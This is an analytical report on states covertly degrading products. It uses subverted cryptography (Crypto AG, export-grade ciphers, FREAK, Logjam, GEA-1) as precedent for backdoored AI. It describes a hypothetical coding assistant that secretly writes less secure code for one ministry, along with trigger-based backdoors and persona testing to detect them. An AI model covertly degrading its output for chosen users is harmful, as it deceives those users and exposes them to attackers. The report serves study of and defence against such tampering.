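# Covertly Degraded AI Outputs as a Tool of State Influence: Lessons from Subverted Cryptography

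## What covert degradation is, and why encryption is the precedent

Covert degradation means making a product work worse for some of its users while it appears to work normally, so that they keep relying on it. A state may want to do this when a rival, or its own citizens, depend on a product that the state can influence. The best documented cases come from encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can read them. Governments now use AI models to write software, research policy and analyse intelligence, which raises the question of whether those models could be covertly degraded too.

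In a hypothetical example, two ministries of one government use the same coding assistant, an AI model that writes programs on request. Each asks for the same hundred small programs. Five of the agriculture ministry's programs have a security hole, and nine of the interior ministry's do. All two hundred programs run. No programmer at the interior ministry has reason to complain, since everybody's code has some holes and 91 of the programs are fine. But an intruder who knows about this pattern can target the interior ministry first.

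Covert degradation can look similar to refusal, censorship, propaganda and spying, but it differs from each. If the assistant refused to work for the interior ministry, the ministry would know at once and could go elsewhere. Censorship keeps a subject away from users, and propaganda tries to influence what they believe, whereas the ministry's login page contains no opinion. Spying copies what the user typed and can leave the answer perfect. Degradation is hardest to separate from spying in encryption, where an agency usually weakens the product in order to read the messages.

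Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, use slightly different categories. They distinguish model sabotage, where an attacker makes a model less capable, from model subversion, where an attacker plants a behaviour that serves the attacker's interests. They count slanted political views as the least worrying kind of subversion, because standard evaluations find them fairly easily. They think benchmarks will catch most sabotage too, which is plausible when a model has become worse for everyone. But the assistant in the example would pass a benchmark that doesn't mention the interior ministry, because the benchmark wouldn't test the assistant's code for the ministry. In their scheme, the assistant has a basic backdoor. A backdoor is a hidden property of a system that gives an advantage to whoever knows about it. In a model, it often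 depends on a trigger, which is a word or circumstance in the input that switches the behaviour on.

### Ciphers, keys and random numbers

A cipher is a method for turning readable text into scrambled text and back. It needs a key, a string of bits (ones and zeros) that the people communicating keep secret. Cryptographers have long held that the method should be public, so that outsiders can look for flaws, and that only the key has to stay secret. By the usual standard, a system is strong if an eavesdropper can do no better than try every possible key (Kostyuk and Landau, 2022, *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG*).

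How long that takes depends on the length of the key. A bit has two possible values, so there are 2ⁿ keys of n bits, and each extra bit doubles the number that the eavesdropper has to try. The user barely notices the extra bit. Schneier, Fredrikson and colleagues (2015), in *Surreptitiously Weakening Cryptographic Systems*, call this an unfair advantage for the defender, since the work of encrypting grows linearly with the length of the key and the work of breaking grows exponentially. For a machine that tries a billion keys a second, the whole search takes roughly this long:

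| Key length | Number of keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
| 56 bits | 72 thousand trillion | 2.3 years |
| 64 bits | 18 million trillion | 585 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 10²² years |

Each bit removed from a key halves the number of possible keys. Anyone who can get a 56-bit key shortened by 16 bits therefore cuts the search by a factor of 65,536, and the encrypted text looks no different.

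All this assumes that the eavesdropper cannot guess the key. Physical sources of randomness are too slow for the number of keys that computers need, so software uses a pseudo-random number generator, which stretches a short random input into a long sequence that looks random. Anyone who can predict the sequence can guess the key, however long it is. In 2006 a developer of Debian, a free operating system, accidentally made keys guessable by disabling two lines in its encryption software that a debugging tool had flagged. Those lines had supplied the generator with most of its randomness. Until May 2008, as Schneier and colleagues recount, affected computers chose from only 32,767 possible keys. The keys were still full length, and the source code was public.

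### Weights, training and prompts

A language model generates text, including computer code, from patterns learned from a very large body of examples. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe this training in the *International AI Safety Report*. A model consists of layers of simple processing units, and when it makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between them, called weights. The model gains general knowledge in a long first stage of training, and developers then refine it with selected examples and with rewards for the outputs they want. The finished product also includes parts outside the model, such as filters that block harmful text. It usually has a system prompt too, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request.

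Nobody can read a model's weights the way a programmer reads code. A security tool can flag an altered line in ordinary software, but a behaviour introduced through training data leaves no such line, so Banerjee and Aarne expect such tampering to be harder to find.

Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone with enough computing power can run a private copy of such an open-weight model, test it, and repeat the test a year later on exactly the same weights. A hosted model stays on its developer's servers, and customers reach it through a website or a programming interface. The developer can change the model overnight or treat two customers differently, and customers see only the answers. The extra vulnerabilities in the interior ministry's code could therefore come from the weights, a system prompt, or some other part of the service, and if the model is hosted, the ministry has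 no direct way to find out which.

### What the buyer cannot see

Good and bad encryption both produce what looks like noise, and even specialists have trouble telling them apart. Schneier (2007) admitted in *How Security Companies Sucker Us With Lemons* that he could not tell whether one company's encrypted memory stick was better than another's. The sticks used the same algorithms and came with the same promises.

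*Why Information Security is Hard*, a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Ross Anderson, explains what happens to a market when buyers cannot judge quality, using an example from the economist Akerlof. Half the used cars on sale are good and worth $3,000, half are bad and worth $1,000, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers offer the average, $2,000. Owners of good cars will not sell at that price, so only bad cars remain and the price drops to $1,000. The usual remedy is an independent evaluation, but Anderson had little faith in schemes where the vendor pays for it, because the vendor can shop around for the evaluator who asks the fewest questions. The sellers Anderson describes only save money on quality, but a state that wants a product to be bad also benefits when buyers cannot judge it.

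The ministries with the coding assistant are somewhat better off than the buyer of a memory stick, because they can read their code and a careful reviewer may find the security flaw. But the reviewer cannot tell from the code whether another customer would have received it without the flaw. To find out, someone has to run a persona test, which gives the assistant the same tasks many times, changes only the stated identity of the customer, and counts how often the flaws appear for each identity.

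### "Nobody but us"

An agency that weakens a widely used product must consider that its own side uses it too. This was rarely a problem in the Second World War, when Germany encrypted with the Enigma machine and the United States with SIGABA. American codebreakers could attack Enigma while protecting SIGABA. Buchanan's *Nobody But Us* starts from that contrast. Now governments, companies and terrorists use the same operating systems, phones and ciphers, so a flaw that exposes an adversary often exposes everyone else.

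The US National Security Agency (NSA) both breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. According to Buchanan, it has reconciled these jobs through an approach called NOBUS, short for "nobody but us", which means securing communications against every form of interception except those that only the United States can carry out. Former NSA director Michael Hayden gave the example of a flaw that takes four acres of supercomputers to exploit. In his view, the agency has no legal or ethical duty to get such a flaw fixed.

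*SIGINT Enabling* (2013), a leaked NSA budget request, applies Hayden's reasoning about flaws the agency finds to flaws it plants. It requests $254.9 million to influence the designs of commercial products, in part covertly, so that the agency can exploit them. It says that "to the consumer and other adversaries", the security of these systems "remains intact".

The international version of Lotus Notes, an office and email program of the 1990s, used 64-bit keys but attached 24 of those bits to each message in a form that only the NSA could unlock. This left the NSA with 40 bits to guess, while anyone else had to guess all 64, which took about 17 million times as much work. The makers described the arrangement in their documentation and advertised it, though Schneier and colleagues think that users may have been completely unaware of it.

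Critics answer that others can find and use the same weakness. Lawfare's *Further Reflections on NOBUS* replies that the failures so far discredit particular designs but not the general idea, and that the technical question is how long exclusive access lasts. The logic is fair, but the estimate depends on who makes it. Anderson pointed out that officials get credit for what they achieve abroad with a secret flaw, while their superiors will probably never learn of foreign successes against targets at home. An agency with these incentives is likely to overrate how exclusive its access is. Buchanan thinks NOBUS worked well for a while but is now ending, as adversaries grow more skilled and companies switch on better encryption by default.

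This reasoning applies poorly to the coding assistant. A backdoor in a cipher can require a secret number, so that only people who have the number can use it. Schneier and colleagues call this property control. If the vulnerabilities in the interior ministry's programs are ordinary ones, any attacker who finds them can exploit them. The assistant instead offers a saboteur what Schneier and colleagues call precision, the ability to weaken one target's system without affecting others, whereas a weak standard harms everyone who follows it.

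### Owning, restricting, standardising

The most direct way for a state to control encryption is to own the company that makes it. The CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service did this in 1970, when they secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss manufacturer of cipher machines. An owner can decide what goes into each machine. But this affects only that company's customers, and it depends on everyone who understands the design keeping quiet.

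A government can also restrict what companies may sell. In the 1990s, US software firms could not freely export strong encryption, so many shipped "export-grade" ciphers that were deliberately weakened, typically by limiting keys to 40 bits. The rule was public, so Schneier and colleagues do not count it as a surreptitious weakening. Foreign customers still had to know how little protection a 40-bit key gave to recognize the harm.

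Buyers who cannot judge a cipher rely on standards, which for much of the world come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST standards bind only American federal agencies, but industries at home and abroad adopt them. Kostyuk and Landau call an algorithm without a standard a mathematical curiosity, unfit for use in products. Whoever steers a standard can therefore reach even careful buyers, because careful buyers follow standards. The NSA is suspected of doing this with Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that NIST approved in 2006, although the cryptographer Nadia Heninger notes in *A History of Cryptographic Backdoors* that there is still no way to prove the backdoor.

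A state that fails by one route may try another. ProPublica's 2013 report on the leaked documents, *The NSA's Secret Campaign to Crack, Undermine Internet Encryption*, describes how the NSA lost a public fight in the 1990s for a backdoor in all encryption, then secretly pursued the same goal. The routes states have used to weaken encryption all have possible counterparts in AI. A state might own or command a developer, restrict which models can be exported, or write the rules that models have to meet.

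### Effect, cause and intent

People who suspect covert degradation tend to treat three questions as one: whether there was a measurable disadvantage, what caused it, and whether anyone intended it. The evidence for each comes from a different source.

For the two ministries, the first means counting faulty programs. Nine in a hundred for one ministry and five in a hundred for the other is weak evidence, since luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time. Ninety in a thousand against fifty in a thousand would be hard to attribute to luck. The tester also needs a baseline, the rate of faulty programs when the request names no ministry. Without it, the tester can't tell whether the interior ministry gets worse code than usual or the agriculture ministry gets better code.

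Even a well-established difference can have several causes. Someone may have trained it into the model or written it into a system prompt, or the model may have learned an association that nobody deliberately put in its training data. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) warns that a compromised model can behave much like a misaligned one, meaning one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, and that misalignment can arise in training without an adversary.

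Intent is even harder to establish. In the Debian case, two lines of code accounted for an enormous effect, yet nothing suggests that the developer meant any harm. Schneier and colleagues still call him a "saboteur", a word they use for a role regardless of intent. They also list plausible deniability among the things a real saboteur wants, so an innocent explanation that fits the facts does not rule out deliberate sabotage. The NSA's budget request states the agency's intent openly but does not identify the weakened products, so outsiders cannot use it to measure an effect. Researchers who have tested Chinese coding models on work for politically sensitive customers can count the security holes in the code, but they cannot see what orders, if any, lay behind them.

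## Crypto AG: an encryption company secretly owned by two intelligence services

Crypto AG's secret owners, the CIA and West Germany's Bundesnachrichtendienst (BND), wrote their own histories of what they did, so there is little doubt about their intent. Governments used the company's machines to protect messages to their embassies and armies, and the owners could break the encryption of many of the machines it exported.

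Much of this became public through a leak. American intelligence officers wrote a history of the operation after 2000, with help from the BND, and German officers compiled an oral history. Journalists at the Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF reported on these papers in February 2020 but published only selected passages. The main official source is *Fall Crypto AG* (2020) by the GPDel, the six-member parliamentary committee that oversees the Swiss intelligence services. The GPDel obtained its own copy of the American history and had no doubt that it was genuine, but found the passages about Switzerland imprecise and sometimes wrong. It investigated only the Swiss side, so the claims about what the CIA and the BND read elsewhere still rest on the agencies' own accounts.

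### From a handshake to a purchase

Crypto AG's founder, the Swedish engineer Boris Hagelin, worked with American intelligence long before he sold the company. *The CIA rigged foreign spy devices for years* (Kornbluh, 2020) reports that the leaked history describes a "handshake deal" of the early 1950s between Hagelin and the American cryptologist William Friedman. It let the NSA decide which countries could buy unbreakable machines and which would get breakable ones. *Intelligence coup of the century* (2020), a press release on ScienceBlogs, dates the unwritten agreement to 1951, a year before the NSA existed, so the earliest dealings must have been with its predecessor. This part of the story does not depend on the leak, because the NSA released many of Friedman's papers in the mid-2010s, including censored versions of his correspondence with Hagelin.

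The unwritten deal with Hagelin could last only as long as he controlled the company, and by June 1970 he was 77. That year the CIA and the BND bought the firm for $5.75 million. Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON* says they became joint owners on 12 June 1970, each with half the shares. Swissinfo's *Investigation opened into Swiss encryption firm linked to CIA* puts the purchase in 1971, but the GPDel, which had access to the American history, also gives 1970.

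The buyers concealed their ownership through a foundation in Liechtenstein. According to Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring's *Operation Rubicon*, only a few people knew about the new ownership, and the company's employees generally did not. The agencies code-named the operation Thesaurus, later Rubicon, and called the company Minerva. Ownership gave them much more control than the handshake agreement had. Kornbluh quotes the Washington Post's finding that the US government controlled "nearly every aspect of Crypto's operations", including hiring, the design of the machines and the choice of sales targets.

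According to the GPDel, the BND left at the end of 1993. Crypto Museum lists the CIA as sole owner from 30 June 1994, which is consistent with the GPDel's date if the share transfer took some months. The later years are less well documented because the American history stops in 1995. DW's *US, Germany spied on countries via Swiss firm* (2020) reports that the CIA stayed until 2018, when the company went into liquidation, while Crypto Museum dates the dissolution to 2019. The GPDel found that after 2001 the Swiss intelligence service could keep getting information about Crypto AG's weak encryption only because the American services agreed to it, which makes a long American role credible.

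### Sound machines and readable ones

Crypto AG sold two kinds of machine, which the GPDel calls "strong" and "weak". A code-breaking agency could break a weak machine's encryption with a realistic amount of effort, but not a strong one's. Which kind a buyer received depended on its country. Switzerland got strong machines, and according to the GPDel, every check of the equipment that Crypto AG supplied to Swiss authorities has confirmed this. Crypto AG was therefore deliberately giving some customers a worse product, as the coding assistant in the earlier example does with the interior ministry.

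Public accounts describe the weakening only in general terms. The owners had the company alter the cipher algorithm so that someone who knew the design could decrypt messages with far less work than trying every key. Customers still set a secret key and had to guard it.

Ordinary tests would not reveal the weakness, because a weakened machine's messages still decrypted correctly and its ciphertext still looked random. To find the flaw, the customer's cryptologists had to discover a shortcut for breaking the cipher that the designers had hidden. They also had nothing to compare the machine with, since they owned only the version meant for their country.

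Swiss officials once tried to get around that last problem with something like a persona test for hardware. In 1977 Crypto AG's former head of research and development told the federal police that German and American intelligence owned the firm and ordered it to build weaknesses into machines for export. The police turned to the army's signals office, which advised them to obtain a suspect machine abroad and analyse it. The office got one from a neighbouring country in 1982. A year later it reported that it could neither prove tampering nor rule it out. The machine's circuits did not match the user documentation, but that could have been due to either tampering or a careless manual.

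Testing was still difficult in 2020. That March, Switzerland's delegate for cybersecurity considered whether officials could inspect the machines of Crypto AG's successor companies before export. He concluded that inspections would take a great deal of time, would hardly produce reliable results, and were unrealistic without the army's cryptologists.

Inside information worked better. From 1993 the Swiss foreign intelligence service collected technical details of the weak encryption methods. These details also helped it look for such methods in equipment Switzerland had bought. The GPDel reports that the Swiss found and repaired weaknesses in several types of device.

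The operation was a loose fit for the NOBUS idea of a weakness that only one agency can use, because anyone who learned a weak algorithm and had the skill could exploit it. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), a post on the blog Electrospaces, describes how members of the Maximator alliance, in which Denmark, Sweden, Germany, the Netherlands and France cooperated from 1976, exchanged these algorithms. Swissinfo also lists Israel and Britain among the countries that knew of the operation or received some of its secrets. The American historians seem to have been unsure of the number. In a passage that Intel Today's *CRYPTO AG* (2020) quotes, they write that customers paid to have their messages read by at least two foreign countries, and possibly by five or six.

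All the countries named were friendly to the United States, so the owners may have kept the secret from the governments that mattered most to them. However, in 1988 the Swiss authorities noticed that Warsaw Pact intelligence services were trying to get Crypto AG machines through third parties.

### What the agencies claim to have read

Most reports put the number of customer countries above 100. An AFP report, SecurityWeek's *Swiss Spies Benefitted From Secret CIA Encryption Firm*, gives about 120 from the end of the Second World War to the start of this century, while Dobson and colleagues write of "over sixty". The two counts may cover different periods. Customers included Iran, India, Pakistan, several Latin American military governments and the Vatican. The Soviet Union and China did not buy from Crypto AG, according to DW, so the operation was mostly useful for reading the messages of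 neutral countries, smaller adversaries and allies.

According to the CIA's history, the machines accounted for roughly 40 percent of the foreign communications that American code-breakers processed for intelligence in the 1980s. In examples Kornbluh lists, the Americans followed Egypt's negotiating strategy at the 1978 Camp David peace talks, monitored Iran's leaders during the hostage crisis that began in 1979, read more than 19,000 messages during the Iran-Iraq War, and passed Argentine messages to Britain during the 1982 Falklands War.

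These are the agencies' accounts of their own success, and Ross Anderson's point about officials getting credit for what they achieve abroad applies here too. Nobody outside the agencies can check the 40 percent figure while the intercepts remain classified. The Black Vault's *Crypto AG* page published the CIA's reply to a request for documents on the company, in which the agency would neither confirm nor deny having any. The GPDel gave some official support on a smaller scale, finding that Switzerland's own use of the weak machines had demonstrably produced useful intelligence. Committee member Philippe Bauer mentioned a hostage affair in Libya, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss intelligence benefited from CIA-Crypto spying affair*.

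The owners' access also gave them awkward knowledge. The National Security Archive's *CIA's Minerva Secret* (2020) reports that the South American dictatorships behind Operation Condor, a joint campaign to abduct and assassinate their opponents, used Crypto AG machines without realising who owned the company. Kornbluh, who works at the same archive, wants the intercepts declassified because they might show what happened to people who disappeared. He also recalls that after a car bomb killed the former Chilean ambassador Orlando Letelier in Washington in 1976, the NSA resisted FBI and Justice Department requests for help with the investigation.

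### Why the sales continued

The engineer's 1977 warning went no further than the authorities. Public suspicion arose after Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto AG sales engineer, in 1992 and accused him of spying. He spent nine months in prison. The BND allegedly paid a $1 million ransom for his release, and Erich Schmidt-Eenboom, a German writer on intelligence, told the Associated Press that the incident was one reason the BND left the operation. Bühler returned to Switzerland in January 1993. Crypto AG dismissed him that spring, and the press began covering his story.

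In 1994 the Swiss federal police questioned Bühler and 20 other people connected with the company. Only two could describe any alleged tampering; the others had heard rumours. The police traced the ownership as far as a Liechtenstein foundation with West German capital, and closed the matter in May 1995 without finding out who owned Crypto AG. The company denied the allegations but was reluctant to name its owners. In 1997 the police gave the company, at its request, a letter summarising the investigation's inconclusive results.

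The Swiss foreign intelligence service, then called the SND, had known since autumn 1993 that American and German intelligence owned Crypto AG and that the company exported machines with weak encryption, but it told the police it had no indications that foreign intelligence services were behind the company. The GPDel believed the SND should have shared what it knew, and had no authority to put its own access and its relations with the Americans ahead of a criminal investigation.

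The allegations also spread abroad. The Baltimore Sun reported on the company in the 1990s, and the Washington Post built on that work in 2020, according to The Diplomat's *What the Tale of ‘Crypto AG’ Reveals About the Nature of US* (2020). In 1998 the magazine Covert Action Quarterly wrote that the United States had for decades read the secret messages of 120 countries that had bought from Crypto AG. Intel Today wondered whether the leaked history was disinformation, because one passage closely resembled this article. The GPDel's assessment of the history makes it more likely that the CIA's historians had read the magazine. In 2015 the BBC reported that Crypto AG had worked with American and British intelligence during the Cold War.

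A largely correct accusation was in print for more than twenty years before the full disclosure. It is hard to know what each customer made of it, but there were reasons to discount it. The accusers had no documents proving ownership, and the Swiss police had investigated and found nothing. Switzerland's neutrality also made the accusation less believable. The GPDel points out that other countries have little reason to expect a threat from Switzerland, which is why a foreign service might want a Swiss company as cover.

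Changing supplier was not obviously safer, either. In 2007 the GPDel received a government fact sheet stating that many makers of encryption devices deliberately built in weaknesses for certain customers, and that the intelligence services of the United States and some of its allies were behind the practice. In one such case, another Swiss manufacturer had sold insecure devices to the federal administration and two large companies. In November 2020 the broadcaster SRF identified it as Omnisec, a competitor of Crypto AG that operated from 1987 to 2018. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* lists the bank UBS and the Swiss intelligence services among Omnisec's customers.

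### Who knew in Switzerland

News outlets reported on the leaked histories on 11 February 2020, and two days later the GPDel opened a formal inspection. It heard 32 current and former officials and found the most useful files in a converted military bunker. It published a report in November. A former federal judge, Niklaus Oberholzer, wrote a secret companion report of about 90 pages.

The GPDel found that the SND first gathered information about Crypto AG on its own, so that it could break the weak machines too, and later did so with American consent. The service's leaders said this was not cooperation, but the GPDel dismissed that as an excuse for not telling their superiors. It concluded that the arrangement was legal, but that the Swiss authorities shared responsibility for what Crypto AG did.

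Within the SND, only the chief and one or two others knew the secret at any time. The first director of the NDB, which replaced the SND, heard about the weak machines in 2010. In 2017 he learned how his service was able to exploit them, and refused to accept a written note on the subject. His successor took the matter more seriously and informed the defence minister, Viola Amherd, on 19 August 2019. The service had kept the secret from every defence minister before her for 26 years. The rest of the government learned of it in November 2019.

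One minister may have heard of it another way. In 1994, according to the American history, Crypto AG's managers told Georg Stucky, a member of parliament on the company's board, who the real owners were, and Stucky told Kaspar Villiger, then the defence minister. Stucky denied having known. Villiger thought he had talked to Stucky about the company but did not remember hearing about its owners. The GPDel could not establish what they had discussed. Its files were also incomplete because Swiss services had destroyed records over the years, sometimes in breach of the rules.

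### What changed, and what stayed legal

The first measures targeted the companies that had taken over parts of Crypto AG's business. In December 2019, shortly before the story broke, the government revoked the general export licences of Crypto International and TCG Legacy. In February 2020 the economic affairs secretariat filed a criminal complaint over possibly false export declarations, and the police seized almost 400 devices. Crypto International had a Swedish owner and reportedly no ties to foreign intelligence. It dismissed its entire staff on 3 July 2020, according to Crypto Museum.

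Prosecutors dropped the case that December. They assumed that the exported machines had been weak and that foreign services had exploited the weaknesses, but found that Swiss intelligence's involvement from 2002 had a sufficient legal basis. The companies had their licences back by the end of the month. The GPDel had already criticised the complaint as an attempt to hand a political problem to the courts.

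The Bundesrat (the federal government) replied to the GPDel's twelve recommendations in *Fall Crypto AG* (2021). It promised to preserve the army's expertise in cryptology and to help its code-breakers keep up with new technology. It also agreed to set criteria for when the intelligence service must bring politically important operations before the government. But it refused to give the defence minister new instruments for handling intelligence affairs, arguing that existing rules already required the service to report such an operation and that the problem was that staff had chosen to keep this one from their superiors. That account is fair, though it gives little reason to expect that more reporting rules would stop future officials from doing the same.

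Swiss law still allows the intelligence service to use a Swiss company jointly with a foreign service to spy on other countries. The GPDel had asked only for a political decision before any such operation, not for a ban. The Bundesrat saw no breach of the Hague Convention's rules on neutrality, and noted that hardly any foreign governments had complained.

For Switzerland as a buyer, the most important recommendation was to stop purchasing encryption from foreign suppliers. The Bundesrat said it would comply as far as possible, but its options were limited. Officials used iPhones, and the government could not inspect Apple's encryption. All the encryption products it used for its two lower levels of classified information came from abroad, and only one Swiss-controlled company still offered an alternative. Even a Swiss supplier could be a risk if it had branches in countries whose laws can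 compel companies to cooperate with the state, a problem that also arises with AI developers.

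## Export-grade ciphers: weak encryption for foreigners that later harmed everyone

Crypto AG's customers could not have known that other countries got a better machine. In the 1990s American software companies also sold foreigners weaker encryption than they sold at home, but they did so to comply with public rules. According to Heninger, the arms regulations listed encryption software as military equipment, and until 1994 a company needed an individual licence to export it. Cash machines and other equipment for bank transactions were exempt. In 1994 the State Department began allowing companies to export approved software to approved countries without individual licences, and companies understood that 40-bit ciphers would be acceptable.

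### What the limits meant

A machine that could try every 40-bit key in one second would need about ten billion billion years to try every 128-bit key. Nobody could break the longer key by guessing, but a well-equipped organisation could break the shorter one whenever it wanted.

40-bit keys also offered less protection every year. If computers double in speed every 18 months, a key search that takes a year in 1995 takes less than an hour in 2015.

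A second limit applied to RSA, then the usual method for a browser and a website to agree on a secret key when others may be listening. The website publishes the product of two large primes that it keeps secret. Anyone can use the product to encrypt a key and send it to the site, but only someone who knows the primes can decrypt it. Export versions could use products of at most 512 bits, or about 155 decimal digits. Finding the primes of such a number is far easier than trying every key of a 512-bit cipher, and researchers first did it publicly in 1999.

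Netscape built both limits into SSL, the protocol it developed in 1995 to secure web pages. A browser for the foreign market requested an "export" mode, and the website replied with a short key kept for this purpose. As Heninger explains the reasoning, a large government could spend enough to break the short key but the public could not, so consumers would still be safe. This is the NOBUS idea, with computing power as the capability that only one agency has. The law was public, but the software set the encryption strength automatically at the start of each connection, and probably few foreign shoppers who typed in a card number knew that a stronger version existed.

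### The Clipper chip

In 1993 the NSA promoted a different compromise, known as key escrow, which would have given users strong encryption and the government a way to decrypt their calls. The Clipper chip, designed for telephones, used an NSA cipher with an 80-bit key, so an ordinary eavesdropper would have had to try about a trillion times as many keys as with an export-grade cipher. But the chip also sent the key along with the call, in a "Law Enforcement Access Field" that officials with a warrant could unlock.

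The chip failed partly because the access did not work reliably. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze published a flaw that let users bypass the escrow, and by 1996 the project had ended. Heninger thinks key escrow can be proved secure in theory but is hard to secure in practice. The proposal also needed public support, which the NSA never won.

Clipper was arguably better for ordinary users than export-grade encryption, since it protected calls against everyone except the US government. But the government had to persuade people to adopt Clipper, while foreign customers got export-grade encryption simply because it was the version on sale. That may be why the cruder method, export-grade encryption, spread so much further.

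### Why the weak modes outlived the rules

The rules began to loosen in 1996, when a California judge found in *Bernstein v. United States* that the arms regulations were unconstitutional because computer code is a form of speech. That year the government also moved encryption from the arms regulations to the Department of Commerce, which relaxed the rules for mass-market and open-source software in 2000. In March 2021 the department's control list still used the old thresholds of 56 bits for ciphers and 512 bits for RSA.

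TLS 1.0, the internet standard that succeeded SSL in 1999, still included the export modes. TLS 1.1 deprecated them, but websites kept supporting them for old browsers. Some weak settings were added after the law changed. In 2005 the developers of Apache, a widely used web server program, built a 512-bit number for export-mode connections into their software. Ten years later about 564,000 servers with certificates that browsers trusted were using it.

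Experts knew that export-grade modes were still around but mostly thought them harmless. Matthew Green's *Attack of the week* (Cryptography Engineering, 2015) explains why. Modern browsers were supposed to use strong encryption even with websites that also supported the weak kind, and people believed that almost no websites still supported it. They also thought an attacker would have to break a 512-bit key for every connection, which seemed too much trouble.

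### FREAK

All of these beliefs turned out to be wrong in March 2015. *A Messy State of the Union* (Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015) describes the broader search that uncovered the flaw that became known as FREAK. The researchers wrote a tool that sends messages to encryption software in the wrong order, to check whether the software rejects them. Of the eight software libraries they tested systematically, six had serious flaws. Some still contained the old code for export keys, and a browser using one of these would accept a short export key even though it had requested normal RSA. An attacker who controlled the connection between a browser and a website could therefore request the export mode in the browser's name. The website would send its short key, and the browser would use it.

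Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet and found that 36.7 percent of servers with browser-trusted certificates accepted export-grade RSA, as did 9.6 percent of the secure sites among the million most popular domains. The affected browsers included Safari, Internet Explorer and Chrome on Android, but not Firefox or Chrome on Windows.

Breaking the keys was also easier than expected. Many servers created one short key and reused it until someone restarted them, often for days, so an attacker had to do the work only once per server. According to Heninger, breaking a key by then took three to four hours of rented computing and cost $75.

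One of the keys that researchers broke belonged to the NSA's website. Breaking it cost around $100, according to Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015). The key let them insert content into the site but gave them no access to the agency's network. The US Senate and Securities and Exchange Commission websites were among those that still accepted export-grade keys on 10 March.

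These figures count websites that were vulnerable, not people who were attacked. Virus Bulletin considered the attack more practical for state-backed attackers than for ordinary criminals, who would have trouble getting between the user and the website. Within a week, the share of servers with trusted certificates that were vulnerable fell from 36.7 to 6.5 percent, but among popular sites the share fell only from 9.6 to 8.5 percent.

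### Logjam

Later in 2015, *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, by Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, described Logjam, a related flaw in Diffie-Hellman, the main alternative to RSA for agreeing on a key. In Diffie-Hellman, each side combines a secret number with a large prime that both know, and they exchange the results. Export versions used primes of at most 512 bits. FREAK had depended on programming mistakes in browsers, but Logjam was a mistake in the protocol itself. The website signed the short numbers it sent, but the signature did not cover whether they were for export or normal mode, so a browser could mistake an export connection for a normal one. Browsers could protect themselves only by refusing short primes. Most had accepted 512-bit primes, and Safari had accepted primes as short as 16 bits.

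Logjam exposed 8.4 percent of the secure sites among the top million domains and 3.4 percent of all servers with trusted certificates, about 489,000 machines. FREAK exposed more, but each Logjam break took much less computation, because most of the work depends only on the prime and 92 percent of the exposed popular sites used one of two primes. After a week of computing on each prime, the researchers could break an individual connection in about 70 seconds.

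The researchers also decrypted their own test connections to the FBI's website. Until April 2015, the site used a 512-bit prime even in its normal mode, so an eavesdropper might have been able to decrypt connections without tampering with them.

Adrian and colleagues estimated that, for some hundreds of millions of dollars, a state could plausibly build hardware to prepare an attack on one 1,024-bit prime within a year. Primes of that size were then in ordinary use. Preparing an attack on the most common one would have let the state listen in on about two thirds of the virtual private networks in the researchers' scans. Leaked documents on the NSA's decryption of such networks fit this explanation, though the researchers accept that the agency may have used other means.

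This capability is expensive, and few others could have had it in 2015. The ability to break 512-bit keys must have looked similar twenty years earlier. Adrian and colleagues believe that the designers of the 512-bit limit meant such keys to be breakable only by the NSA, and that faster computers and better algorithms then let many others break them. The NSA lost this advantage while the weak modes were still in use. Restricting those modes to foreigners also failed, because a server that supports both weak and strong modes cannot determine where a customer is from and only receives a request, which an attacker can change.

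### GEA-1: a 64-bit key worth 40

The export modes had the word "export" in their technical names. European standards bodies worked under comparable restrictions, but in at least two cases they complied by adopting ciphers that looked stronger than they were.

GEA-1 protected data on GPRS, the service that gave many people their first mobile internet connection. An expert group of the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) designed the cipher in 1998. In its public report, the group called for a 64-bit key and said that the algorithm should be "generally exportable". It also said that the cipher gave adequate protection against eavesdropping on GPRS. The report did not explain how much strength the designers had given up, and the algorithm stayed secret.

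More than twenty years later, an anonymous source gave GEA-1's design to a group of cryptographers, who confirmed that it was genuine by testing it against commercial phones. *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2* (Beierle, Derbez and colleagues, 2021) explains that the cipher uses the key to fill three registers, or short stores of bits. Two of these together hold 64 bits but can start in only 2⁴⁰ different states, rather than close to 2⁶⁴. An attacker can therefore find the key with about as much work as trying every key of a 40-bit cipher. Lotus Notes also gave up 24 bits, but only to the NSA, whereas anyone who worked out GEA-1's design could exploit its weakness.

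To test whether the weakness could be accidental, the researchers varied the wiring of the registers at random. In a million attempts, they found no version nearly as weak as the real one. Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *A backdoor in mobile phone encryption from the 90s still exists* (2021) reports that one of them, Christof Beierle, compared the odds of this happening by chance to getting six correct numbers in the German lottery twice in a row. Their paper also mentions a 1998 French decree that exempted ciphers from authorisation if an attacker could break them in 2⁴⁰ trials. The match with the cipher's strength is suggestive, but the exemption covered use and import, not export.

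An ETSI spokesperson then told Vice, in *Bombshell report finds phone network encryption was deliberately weakened*, that the institute had followed "export control regulations that limited the strength of GEA-1". The case is unusually clear because the weakness was measured, a test showed that it was very unlikely to have arisen by chance, and ETSI admitted that the weakening was deliberate.

GEA-1's weakness alone would not have proved that someone weakened it on purpose. Its successor, GEA-2, appeared about a year later, after governments had eased the controls. The researchers broke it too, in about 2⁴⁵ steps, only some 34 times as much work as GEA-1 took, although the attack is harder to use because it needs far more known text. But the team found no sign that anyone had weakened GEA-2 on purpose. Someone who looked only at effective strength might have suspected deliberate weakening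 in both ciphers or in neither.

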